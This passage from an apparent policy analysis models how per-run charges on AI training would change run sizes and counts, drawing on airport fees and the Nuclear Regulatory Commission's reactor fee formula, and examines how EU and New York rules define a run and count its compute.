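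Wei calculates that if the airport returned 40% of the $1,000 fees to the airlines, they would be as well off as before the fee, and the airport would keep the other 60%. This result depends on competition between the airlines. It could not arise in the example with a single developer, where the developer lost more than the government collected. Each airline in Wei's model gains passengers by flying more often than its competitor, so both fly smaller aircraft more often than is cheapest, and either would lose passengers if it alone cut its flights. A fee on every flight pushes both airlines at once towards fewer flights with larger aircraft, which is cheaper.

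AI developers may be in a similar position if they do some of their runs mainly to release models as often as their competitors do. A per-run charge would then cost them less than the single-developer example suggests. But Wei's profit figures don't include the harm to passengers, who have fewer departure times to choose from. The model also fixes the total number of travellers, so passengers can't switch to a train or stay at home. Less frequent releases might similarly hurt AI companies' customers.

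Wei's prediction is only as reliable as its assumptions about costs and passengers. These come from statistical estimates he made with Hansen, which makes them more credible than invented figures, but the route is hypothetical. Even the smaller of the model's two fees is about ten times the fixed part of Logan's fee, so the results in Boston neither confirm nor contradict the model.

Schorr modelled a broader reform that replaced landing fees based on weight with a flat fee per landing. It also replaced the federal aviation taxes, most of which depend on fares or the number of passengers, with $400 per departure and $1.30 per mile flown. With three airlines on a route, the model's aircraft became about 80% larger at every distance. Only about a fifth of the increase came from changing the landing fees. The rest came from changing the taxes, which raise about four times as much money. As in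 the developer example, a fixed charge that is small compared with the other costs of a flight has a small effect on aircraft size.

Schorr also calculated how much profit an airline would lose by choosing the wrong aircraft size. Under the existing fees, an airline with one competitor could earn 90% of the maximum profit with any aircraft from about 60 to 320 seats, if it adjusted its number of flights. With five competitors, the range narrowed to about 95 to 175 seats. Keeping the old run size also cost the example developer very little. If Schorr's result carries over to AI, developers with many close competitors would have more reason to adjust run size than those with few.

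For a market five times as large, the model predicts five times as many flights with the same 45-seat aircraft, which Schorr admits contradicts experience. He attributes the problem to his assumption that passengers always value an additional flight equally, whether there are five flights a day or 25. The prediction of 80% larger aircraft relies on the same assumption, so probably only its direction is reliable.

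Measurements are scarce. Federal Trade Commission staff mention earlier surcharges at busy hours, on all aircraft at London's Heathrow and on general aviation at airports in the New York area. They write that flights seem to have moved to quieter hours, but that nobody had rigorously estimated the effect. Two years later, the number of busy-hour flights at Heathrow had risen again, perhaps because demand had grown. Operators could also avoid these surcharges by rescheduling, without changing their number of flights or the size of their aircraft.

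### One fee for every reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover about 90% of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for work on a particular company's application or inspection. It recovers most of the rest, such as the cost of writing rules, through annual fees. It divided the total annual fee for power reactors equally among them, so every reactor paid the same sum whatever its size.

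The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Variable Annual Fee Structure for Small Modular Reactors* (2016) explains how charging the same annual fee for each reactor would affect a new type of plant. A small modular reactor produces up to 1,000 megawatts of heat, and a company can install several of them, called modules, on one site. A site with 12 modules would owe 12 annual fees, or almost $54 million a year at 2015 rates. Fort Calhoun, then the smallest reactor in operation, paid about $4.5 million.

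The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule Amending 10 CFR Part 171* makes a closer comparison. Twelve modules of NuScale's design would produce 1,920 megawatts of heat. The Duane Arnold plant in Iowa produced 1,912 megawatts with a single reactor and would pay one-twelfth as much in fees. If about 30% of the heat became electricity and the plants ran 90% of the time, the fee would add about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of electricity from the 12 modules, and about 0.1 cents for the single reactor. A charge of that size could plausibly influence which design a power company bought, but the agency was concerned with fairness, as the law required, and did not estimate that effect.

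The flat fee had caused little trouble for existing reactors, the largest of which was only three times as powerful as the smallest. The agency had tried dividing its costs more finely, but by 1995 it had concluded that this took a lot of work and made little difference to what companies paid. Small modular reactors, however, could range from 30 to 1,000 megawatts, a factor of more than 30. A fixed charge is a tolerable approximation only when the units are similar in size. Training runs vary even more than the proposed reactors, because a developer makes both small experiments and very large final runs. A fixed charge would be easier to defend if it applied only to runs above a high threshold, since those would cover a narrower range of sizes.

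### The alternatives

The agency's staff first considered basing each reactor's fee on its risk to public health and safety. They dropped this idea because the necessary risk assessments would be expensive and the available methods might not distinguish well enough between reactors. Engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades and can at least attempt such an assessment. A charge based on the danger of an AI model would have the same problems, and people have much less experience assessing that danger.

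The final analysis compared four options. The first was to change nothing, in which case owners of small reactors could have asked for exemptions but might not have received them. The agency also thought that if it expected a fee to be unfair, it should change the rule instead of relying on exemptions, which it meant for rare cases.

The second option was to treat all the modules on a site as one unit, up to a total of 4,500 megawatts, roughly the size of the largest existing reactor. This would have solved the problem for a site with 12 modules, which would pay one fee, but it would have penalized sites with few modules, because a site with only one would pay the same fee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated that the fee came to about $31,123 per megawatt for one 160-megawatt module and $2,594 per megawatt for 12. (These figures imply a fee of nearly $5 million, not $4.5 million,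 but the twelvefold difference would be the same for any fee.)

The third option was a separate flat fee for small modular reactors, which might have been lower than the ordinary fee. It would still have been the same for a 160-megawatt module as for an 800-megawatt one, and the operator of a site with 12 modules would have paid it 12 times. The agency chose the fourth option, a fee based on the total power of the modules on a site.

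### The 2016 formula

Under the rule that took effect in June 2016, a site with up to 250 megawatts pays only a minimum fee, which would have been $153,250 at 2015 rates. A site with between 250 and 2,000 megawatts pays the minimum plus a sum for each megawatt above 250. The rate is

(maximum fee − minimum fee) / 1,750

so that the fee rises smoothly to the maximum at 2,000 megawatts. From there to 4,500 megawatts the site pays the maximum, which is the same as the fee for an ordinary reactor. Above 4,500 the calculation starts again for the additional power, without a second minimum fee.

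If the maximum is $4.5 million, the rate is about $2,480 per megawatt. The table compares the old fee, the option of counting a site as one unit, and the formula, for modules of 160 megawatts (in millions of dollars a year):

| Modules on the site | Equal fee per reactor | Site counted as one unit | 2016 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
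| 12 | 54 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

A power company adding a seventh module to a site with six would pay an extra $4.5 million a year under the old fee, about $0.4 million under the formula, and nothing if the site counted as one unit. The formula also gives the company no reason to prefer large modules to small ones on a given site, because the fee depends only on their total power.

Between 2,000 and 4,500 megawatts, the fee is still a fixed charge per site, so a company would pay $4.5 million for one site of 4,000 megawatts and $9 million for two sites of 2,000. The agency accepted this because existing reactors of that size also pay a flat fee. A similar formula for AI, applied to a developer's total compute, would work like a compute charge for medium-sized developers and like a fixed charge for the largest, and it would not discourage the largest from using more compute once they reached the maximum.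 Reactors are also easier to add up than training runs, because everyone can agree on how many a site has and how much power each may produce.

Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, objected that owners of existing reactors should not subsidise new ones. The agency replied that any new reactor would lower the others' fees, since more companies would share the same budget. A small reactor would lower them by less than a large one, and the difference would be at most about 1% of each existing reactor's fee.

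If a regulator divided a fixed budget equally among AI training runs, the charge per run would rise as the number of runs fell, which would not happen with a fixed rate. Suppose the regulator needs $10 million a year and charges $100,000 for each of 100 runs. If developers respond by combining runs and make only 80, the regulator has to charge $125,000 each to raise the same amount, which gives developers a reason to combine a few more. The effect would be negligible if runs cost many millions of dollars, but it could matter if the regulator also charged for small experiments.

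The agency justified its formula mainly by the economic benefit a company gets from its licence, measured by thermal power. It could not say how much work a small modular reactor would cause, because none was operating, and it promised to review the formula once it had cost data. The 2016 rule covered only reactors cooled with ordinary water. In 2023 the agency extended the formula to other types of small modular reactor and added a lower fee scale for sites with up to 250 megawatts. In its 2024 fee rule, the agency noted that no small modular reactor was operating yet, so it would charge no annual fee under the formula that year.

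## How large the effect would be for AI developers

In the model, a per-run charge F makes each run larger by the proportion F/k, where k is the developer's own fixed cost for the run. The earlier example used a k of $10 million, but for real runs k probably ranges from about $100 for an automated experiment to roughly $100 million for the largest final runs.

### What final runs cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of 41 final training runs, each among the ten largest of its time. They counted electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. They put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, but the chips were still worth most of that after the run. Estimates from cloud rental prices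 were about twice as high on average. By either method, costs had grown roughly 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The trend at the time pointed to a cost of roughly $300 million. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the record costs in Epoch AI's database rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, while the trend implies about 18-fold. Either growth in the largest final runs has slowed, or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate them.

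### Experiments, final runs and customers

Final runs take up a small part of what developers spend on research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs of released models. They also estimate that MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million on final runs and Z.ai 12.3% of its $216 million. Both are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

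The shares are rough, since Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the companies used their chips and what they paid for them. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and would be about 12% without them.

Cottier and colleagues had estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, so the final run would be at least a quarter of the total. The two estimates don't really conflict, because Cottier and colleagues counted the work on one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on R&D in a year.

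Developers also use the same chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and put a larger share into R&D the year before. Its cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

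Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its prospectus. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $7.33 billion in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on them, of which $2.38 billion went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of its models, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it splits compute between training and research.

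These breakdowns don't give the number of runs, which determines how much a per-run charge would raise. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs in 2024. If all of that had gone to experiments averaging $1 million each, it would have run 4,500, and a charge of $100,000 per run would have cost it $450 million. At an average of $100,000, it would have run 45,000 and owed $4.5 billion. The real number must be lower, because some of the money went to generating synthetic data, which isn't training. But OpenAI would have owed only $2 million for the final runs of even 20 released models, so almost all the revenue would come from experiments.

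### What a run costs before any compute

Staff time is probably the largest part of k. For four large models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers, engineers and their managers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. GPT-4 had 284 credited contributors and used about $90 million of hardware over its development. If staff made up the same share of its development cost, they would have cost roughly $40 million to $95 million.

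These estimates come from lists of contributors. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model and earned $330,000 a year. Later disclosures haven't helped much, because Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. It is also unclear how much of the staff cost belongs to the final run. Someone who spends six months on experiments and a month supervising the final run adds to k for all of those runs, and a company can't easily divide that person's cost among them.

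Legal compliance adds much less. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a non-profit that works on AI governance, priced the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five more staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, at San Francisco salaries, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The costs per model were:

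| Compute | Internal testing | External testing | Documents and quality management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.82 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.41 million |

A hundred times as much compute raises the cost of compliance by only about 70%, so compliance is nearly a fixed cost as the model defines it. But the small increase is mostly an assumption, because nobody had done this work under the Act when The Future Society made its estimate. It based the price of outside testing on talks with experts and on costs in other regulated industries, since academics and non-profits were doing such testing at costs that didn't reflect a market price.

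The Future Society concluded that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, which it called negligible. That investment includes the full price of the chips, which are later used to train other models. Compliance would cost between 2% and 3% of the $40 million spent on GPT-4's final training run. That is still small, and a developer would do some of the required testing even without a law. A charge of $100,000 per run would increase the compliance cost by about a tenth, and a charge of $10 million would make it about ten times as large.

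These duties apply when a developer releases a model, so most experiments don't trigger them. For an experiment, k is mainly the cost of the time someone spends setting it up and reading the results. At $330,000 a year, three weeks of one person's time costs about $19,000. If that person writes a script that launches 196 runs, as in one of the studies in *SLDBench v2*, k falls to about $100 per run.

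### Three cases

The cases below assume that each developer has a fixed budget and that compute makes up five-sixths of the cost of each run before any charge (a is 0.6 and b is 0.5 in the formula). In every case k is one-fifth of the compute, so the results differ only because of the scale of the runs.

The final run uses $500 million of compute, close to the estimate for Grok 4, and has a k of $100 million, enough to pay about 300 people for a year. The same developer runs 1,000 experiments a year, each with $100,000 of compute and a k of $20,000. The figures for the university group are invented. It makes ten runs a year, each with $50,000 of compute and a k of $10,000.

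| Case | No charge | $100,000 per run | $10 million per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer's final run | $500 million of compute | 0.1% larger | 10% larger |
| Frontier developer's experiments | 1,000 runs of $100,000 | 167 runs of $600,000 | 2 runs of $50 million |
| University group | 10 runs of $50,000 | 1 run of $490,000 | No runs |

Even the 10% in the first row is probably too high. To enlarge its final runs by 10%, the developer would have to make about 9% fewer of them, which a company that makes two or three a year can't do. It would also gain almost nothing, because if it paid the $10 million and kept its runs at the old size, its results would be worth only about 0.04% less than with the best size. The charge would have to reach about $50 million before the best size in the model was 50% larger than the old one.

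The effect on the final run depends on k, which could be much lower than $100 million if most staff costs grow with compute. If only the cost of compliance is fixed, at about $1 million, a charge of $10 million would make the best size 11 times as large, or $5.5 billion of compute. This is not a forecast, because the larger runs would be worth less than 1% more to the developer than runs of the old size with the charge paid. When k is a tiny part of a run's cost, the formula gives large changes in size that bring the developer little benefit.

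Adjusting the size of experiments brings a large gain. A developer that paid $100,000 per run and kept its experiments at their old size could afford 545 of them. The 167 larger runs it could make instead would together be worth about 20% more than those 545. If the developer could also cut its budget, it would make just over 100 runs.

But one experiment with $600,000 of compute often isn't a reasonable substitute for several small ones, although the model treats it as one. A researcher who wants to compare six ways of preparing data needs six runs. The developer might prefer to pay the charges on its 1,000 experiments, which would total $100 million, about 1% of the $9 billion that Epoch AI gives as OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025. At $10 million per run, the total would be $10 billion, and hardly any small experiment is worth $10 million. The developer would then give up most of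 them, unless it could get the regulator to count many experiments as one run.

Even the smaller charge would be a heavy burden for MiniMax. If it ran 1,000 experiments a year, it would owe $100 million, compared with an R&D compute budget of $141 million. This is because its experiments would have to be small, averaging about $109,000 of compute each. OpenAI would face as heavy a burden if it divided its whole R&D budget into runs of that size, but it can afford much larger runs.

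A start-up's final runs fall in between. Denain and Wu put the compute for MiniMax's Hailuo 02 at about $18 million, though it could be from $5 million to $51 million. With k at a fifth of $18 million, a charge of $100,000 would enlarge such a run by about 3%. A charge of $10 million would raise the best size nearly fourfold to $68 million, which is almost half of MiniMax's yearly R&D compute. If the company makes only one run of this kind a year, it can't merge it with another, so it would either pay the charge or drop the model.

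The university group has the fewest choices. With a charge of $100,000 it can afford a single run, which in the model is worth about 21% less than the ten runs the group made before. That probably understates the loss, since a single run can't be a useful experiment. The group might stop training and study models that companies have already released, as Faivre and Cen expect downstream companies to do. A charge of $10 million is more than 16 times the group's whole budget.

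### Limits on merging runs

A developer that wants larger runs needs enough linked chips for them. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would take about 100 days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. A run 10% larger would take ten more days, and one three times as large would take ten months. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, presumably because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. It found that training times for leading models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). After that, a developer can enlarge a run only by using more chips at once.

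Those chips may be hard to get at short notice. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports. When demand exceeds that capacity, it buys short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. A larger final run would therefore mean either paying more per unit or serving fewer customers. The shortage matters less for experiments, because merging six of them into one run of the same total compute takes no extra chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and one million are enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once.

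Merging two runs into one also raises the chance that a developer ends up with no usable model. Suppose one final run in 20 produces an unusable model because of a design mistake. A developer that makes two runs has a 1 in 400 chance that both fail, if the mistakes are unrelated, while a developer that merges them has a 1 in 20 chance of ending up with nothing. Both lose the same amount of compute on average, but a company planning a launch will care about the worst case. Hardware faults matter less because developers save copies of the model during training and can restart from the last one.

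Release schedules have already limited the size of some runs. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not scale it up because doing so would have taken more time and competitors were putting it under strong pressure. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. If so, OpenAI responded to competition by making the final run smaller and using more compute for experiments, the opposite of what a per-run charge encourages. A charge of $10 million would be small next to the cost of releasing a flagship model months late.

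Fewer experiments would also slow a developer's learning, and companies seem to need them even when they can learn from others' work. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to copy what had worked and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI points out that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and doubts that copying can replace experiments.

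A per-run charge would still make copying more attractive. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train MiniMax's own models, a practice called distillation. A company that learns from a rival model's answers can skip some of its own experiments, and it would owe the charge only for training on the answers, not for collecting them.

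## What counts as one run, and where the charge begins

A company that pays per run has to know how many runs it has made. The count seems obvious for a final run that takes three months on one cluster, but less so when developers stop and restart training, build several models from one starting point, or train models on the output of other models. The frontier developer that owed $100 million for its 1,000 experiments would owe only $100,000 if the law counted the whole research project as one run.

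### Where a run begins and ends

If a run is one continuous use of computing power, any interruption ends it, and training on a large cluster is often interrupted. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 report by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the rate at about one hardware failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 chips. If every failure forced a restart from the last saved copy of the model, and every restart counted as a new run, 100 days of training would come to 4,800 runs. At $100,000 per run, the developer would owe $480 million. To avoid this, a definition has to treat training that resumes from a saved copy as the same run.

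But developers also start new work from saved copies. To fine-tune a model, a developer loads its parameters and continues adjusting them, much as it would when resuming a run after a hardware fault. The data, method and purpose are different, but each can change gradually.

Whether later training counts as a separate run mattered less when that training was small. The JRC report estimates that one round of fine-tuning for the largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, the large first run that gives a model its general abilities. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of the compute came after pre-training. Some developers may also move to continuous training, in which they keep updating one model and compute builds up with no clear start or end. Such a developer might owe a per-run charge only once, however many years the training continued.

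Compute is also hard to assign when one model trains on another's outputs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the compute for DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped to train it. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, say that DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Both accounts can be true if an early version of R1 helped to train V3 and the finished R1 was then built on V3. In that case there is no clear way to assign the compute to one model or the other. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, similarly criticizes the EU's AI Act for presuming a mostly linear chain from model to product, when in practice models build on each other's outputs.

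### When a developer gains from counting fewer runs, or more

A hypothetical developer spends $90 million of compute on a base model, $30 million on reinforcement learning, and then $10 million on fine-tuning for each of three products. The table compares a charge of $1 million on every run with a charge of $5 million on every run that costs more than $100 million.

| What the law treats as one run | $1 million per run, no threshold | $5 million per run above $100 million |
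|---|---|---|
| Each stage of training | 5 runs, $5 million due | No run above the threshold, nothing due |
| Each product, with all the training behind it | 3 runs, $3 million due | 3 runs of $130 million, $15 million due |
| The base model and everything built from it | 1 run, $1 million due | 1 run of $150 million, $5 million due |

The developer wants all of this counted as one run if there is no threshold, and each stage counted separately if there is one. A rule that adds up all the training behind a model stops a developer from splitting a run to stay under a threshold, but makes it easier to merge runs where there is no threshold. The middle row is the most expensive with the threshold because it counts the $120 million of shared training three times.

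A 1% charge on compute would come to $1.5 million in every row, as long as the law counted each dollar of compute only once. The formulas for size and number don't show this practical advantage of the compute charge.

Some merging changes the training itself, as when a developer replaces six experiments with one larger run. Merging only on paper doesn't change the compute used or any harm from that compute, so the government gets no benefit in return for any revenue it loses.

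### How current rules draw the line

The laws and guidelines that come closest to defining a run were written to decide which models need extra oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as California's law does. It adds later training to the original run and compares the total with 10^26 operations. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much compute. The Act's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, so companies that train a model together can't easily avoid the threshold by each counting only its own share.

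The Act is much less precise about how many models a family contains. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and the largest developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. This may be acceptable when the only consequence is another report, but if a $5 million charge depended on the same decision, companies would be helping to decide when they owed it.

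The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that techniques such as distillation make it difficult to say where one model ends. The Commission therefore defines a model broadly, to include everything its provider does to it from the start of the large pre-training run, even after release. Smaller experiments before that run are excluded. Under this definition, the invented family of three products is one model.

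The one-third rule for modifications by other companies comes from the same guidelines. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models in the Act's highest-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. It says few modifications may currently reach a third.

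Under this test, a charge per model would give companies a reason to leave further training to the original developer. Suppose someone spends $35 million on further training of a base model that cost $90 million. If another company does the work, it counts as a new model and the charge is due, but if the original developer does it, there is no new model and no charge.

### What compute belongs to a run

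A threshold also needs a rule for adding up compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider counts compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate private training data. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs it uses for distillation.

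The JRC report proposes a narrower rule, under which a developer would count the computation that directly contributes to updating the finished model's parameters. It could skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total. If a developer merged several versions of a model, it would count their shared base once and add the separate training of each version. Applying the same approach to a family of products would prevent the triple counting in the invented example. When a developer builds a model from several existing ones, the report recommends counting only the largest for the sake of practicality, even though this may undercount the total.

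Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything they spend on a project, including failed experiments and teacher models, because companies could arrange their work to avoid a narrower rule. They would exempt activities whose only effect is to reduce risks to society, and open resources that a developer gets for free, unless the developer released them shortly before. They also want an itemised report, similar to a company's financial accounts, that an auditor could check. The table compares the three approaches.

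| Does the developer count compute for… | European Commission | JRC report | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed experiments? | No | No | Yes |
| Generating private training data? | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Training its own teacher model? | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Training that only makes the model safer? | Yes | Yes | No |

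The Commission's draft had included teacher models, as Casper and colleagues noted with approval, but its final guidelines left them out.

These choices can determine whether a developer owes anything. By Cottier and colleagues' estimate, a model whose final training run costs $60 million takes $72 million to $240 million of compute to develop. Its cost could therefore be well below a $100 million threshold under the JRC report's rule but well above it under the rule Casper and colleagues prefer.

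The broad rule makes sense for oversight, since a small model that learned from a powerful teacher may be nearly as capable. Counting the same compute towards two models also does little harm when the threshold only triggers safety duties. The rule works less well for a charge, because the developer pays twice for the same compute. A developer that trained a $200 million teacher and a $20 million student would pay $5 million for the teacher, then another $5 million for the student because the teacher's compute had pushed it over the threshold.

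Exempting safety work would remove the penalty on making a model safer, but the JRC report warns that safety training often improves capabilities too, and that the exemption would make the count less coherent. A charge would also give companies a stronger reason to classify training as safety work. Casper and colleagues recognise this problem and would require a justification that auditors could check.

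Total compute is also easier to measure than the number of runs. According to the JRC report, a regulator can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long the developer used them and how busy they were, whatever the training method. But current tools can't divide a chip's activity between two processes that share it. A regulator could therefore use records of chip use to bill a developer for compute, but might not be able to tell from them how many runs the developer had made.

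Casper and colleagues mention that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, though they leave the details to others. A charge could also apply to developers or model families, but a fixed charge per family would give developers a reason to have fewer of them.

### A charge that starts at $100 million

A threshold has the large advantage of exempting small experiments and university groups, which a flat charge per run harms most. The example here starts the charge at $100 million of compute, close to the cost of 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines give the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second and assume that training achieves half of that. At this rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which cost about $110 million at the roughly $2 per chip-hour implied by the estimates for Grok 4.

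Suppose that a run with compute spending x (in millions of dollars) produces results worth 2√(x*·x) to the developer, where x* is a number that differs between developers. After paying for the compute, the developer gains

2√(x*·x) − x

The developer's gain after paying for compute is largest when x equals x*, so x* is the size it prefers. Its gain at that size is also x*. A developer that prefers a $121 million run therefore gains $121 million from it. If it stops at the $100 million threshold instead, the results are worth $220 million, so it gains $120 million, only $1 million less.

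For any preferred size above $100 million, stopping at the threshold costs the developer

x* − (20√x* − 100) = (√x* − 10)²

The developer stops at the threshold if the gain from going on to its preferred size is less than the charge. Otherwise it pays the charge and makes the run at its preferred size, because the charge doesn't depend on size above the threshold.

| Charge on runs above $100 million | Preferred sizes that developers cut to $100 million |
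|---|---|
| $100,000 | Up to $106 million |
| $1 million | Up to $121 million |
| $5 million | Up to about $150 million |
| $20 million | Up to about $209 million |

Even a small charge affects a wide range of run sizes, because a run slightly smaller than the preferred size is nearly as good. A $100,000 charge is 0.1% of a $100 million threshold, but it leads developers to shrink runs that would have been up to 6% above the threshold.

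With a $5 million charge on runs above $100 million, a developer that prefers a $140 million run makes a $100 million run instead. It loses about $3.4 million, uses 29% less compute and pays the government nothing. A developer that prefers $160 million would lose $7 million by stopping at $100 million, so it pays the $5 million and doesn't shrink its run. Nobody makes a run between $100 million and about $150 million.

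Just above the threshold, a per-run charge makes runs smaller, though it usually makes them larger. Far above the threshold it has its usual effect, since a developer planning two $200 million runs could save $5 million by combining them. Whether the government should welcome the smaller runs depends on the harm they do, but it seems unlikely that runs costing between $100 million and $150 million do most of the harm. The same calculation applies to other thresholds for a fixed charge, such as a power threshold like Alberta's 75 megawatts for data centres.

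The exact range depends on the formula for value. A developer that needs at least $130 million of compute to match a competitor would lose much more by stopping at $100 million, and would probably pay the charge. A developer that could spend the savings on more experiments, which are exempt, would lose less and might stop at $100 million even if it preferred a $170 million run.

Measurement error matters a great deal when a charge begins abruptly at a threshold. The Commission accepts compute estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports $95 million might have used $123 million. The JRC report recommends estimating compute in two ways, from chip use and from the size of the model and its training data, and taking the geometric mean. In its sample the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gave $85 million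 and the other $119 million, the mean would be just over $100 million and the developer would owe $5 million. Estimates this uncertain are adequate for deciding which models a regulator should examine, but not for setting a large charge.

The number of runs above a fixed threshold is also very hard to predict. The JRC report's projections for dates from August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. A charge of $5 million per model would therefore raise between $125 million and about $10 billion. The report recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator would have a manageable number of models to assess.

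### Evidence that developers stay below thresholds

There is very little evidence of how developers respond to compute thresholds. The JRC report found no evidence in 2025 that developers were combining models to get around them. It predicted, based on incentives, that thresholds would push developers towards methods that save compute. It also warned that this could discourage useful techniques such as merging separately trained models, which adds their compute together without adding as much capability. The report doesn't measure how developers have responded.

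It is also early to look for effects, because the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's law takes effect in 2027. Both impose duties above a threshold, so developers have an incentive to stay below it to avoid the cost of compliance, which works like a charge in the model.

The Future Society estimates a compliance cost of about €1.4 million, or roughly $1.5 million, for a model with 10^26 FLOP. In the formula, a fixed charge of that size would lead developers to cut runs of up to about $126 million to the $100 million threshold. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a narrow gap in run sizes, because published estimates of a model's compute can differ by a factor of two. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about $11 million of compute at the same prices. A compliance cost of about €1 million there would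 leave a gap from $11 million to about $19 million, which should be easier to detect. But developers would do some of the required testing anyway, so the incentive to shrink runs is weaker than these figures suggest.

Developers can choose to stay below a threshold. According to the JRC report, they typically know whether a model will exceed one about one to three weeks before pre-training starts, and EU rules require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. The lack of evidence so far that developers avoid thresholds probably reflects how recent and inexpensive the duties are more than how developers would respond to a charge of several million dollars.

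### Charging only for the excess

A government can remove the jump by charging only for the compute above the threshold. Suppose the developer pays a rate r on each dollar of compute spending beyond $100 million. At size x, one more dollar of compute adds √(x*/x) to the value of the results and costs 1 + r, so the best size is

x = x*/(1 + r)²

or $100 million if this gives less. With a 5% rate, a developer that prefers $150 million makes a run of $136 million and owes $1.8 million. One that prefers $105 million still stops at the threshold, as does anyone who prefers up to about $110 million. But crossing the threshold by one dollar now costs five cents instead of $5 million, so there is no empty range of sizes above it.

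A rate of about 1.3% is enough to raise about $5 million from a developer that prefers a $500 million run. At that rate, developers would cut runs to the threshold only if they preferred runs of less than about $103 million, compared with about $150 million under the flat $5 million charge. But the $500 million run would shrink to about $487 million, whereas the flat charge would leave it unchanged.

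The exemption again makes it matter what counts as one run. If each run has its own $100 million exemption, the developer of the hypothetical family of products owes $2.5 million at a 5% rate if the law counts the whole family as one run, and nothing if it counts each stage separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoided a similar problem by adding up the power of all the modules on a site. For AI, the simplest equivalent is one exemption a year for each developer. A developer that used $600 million of compute in a year would owe 5% of $500 million, or $25 million, however it divided the compute into runs.

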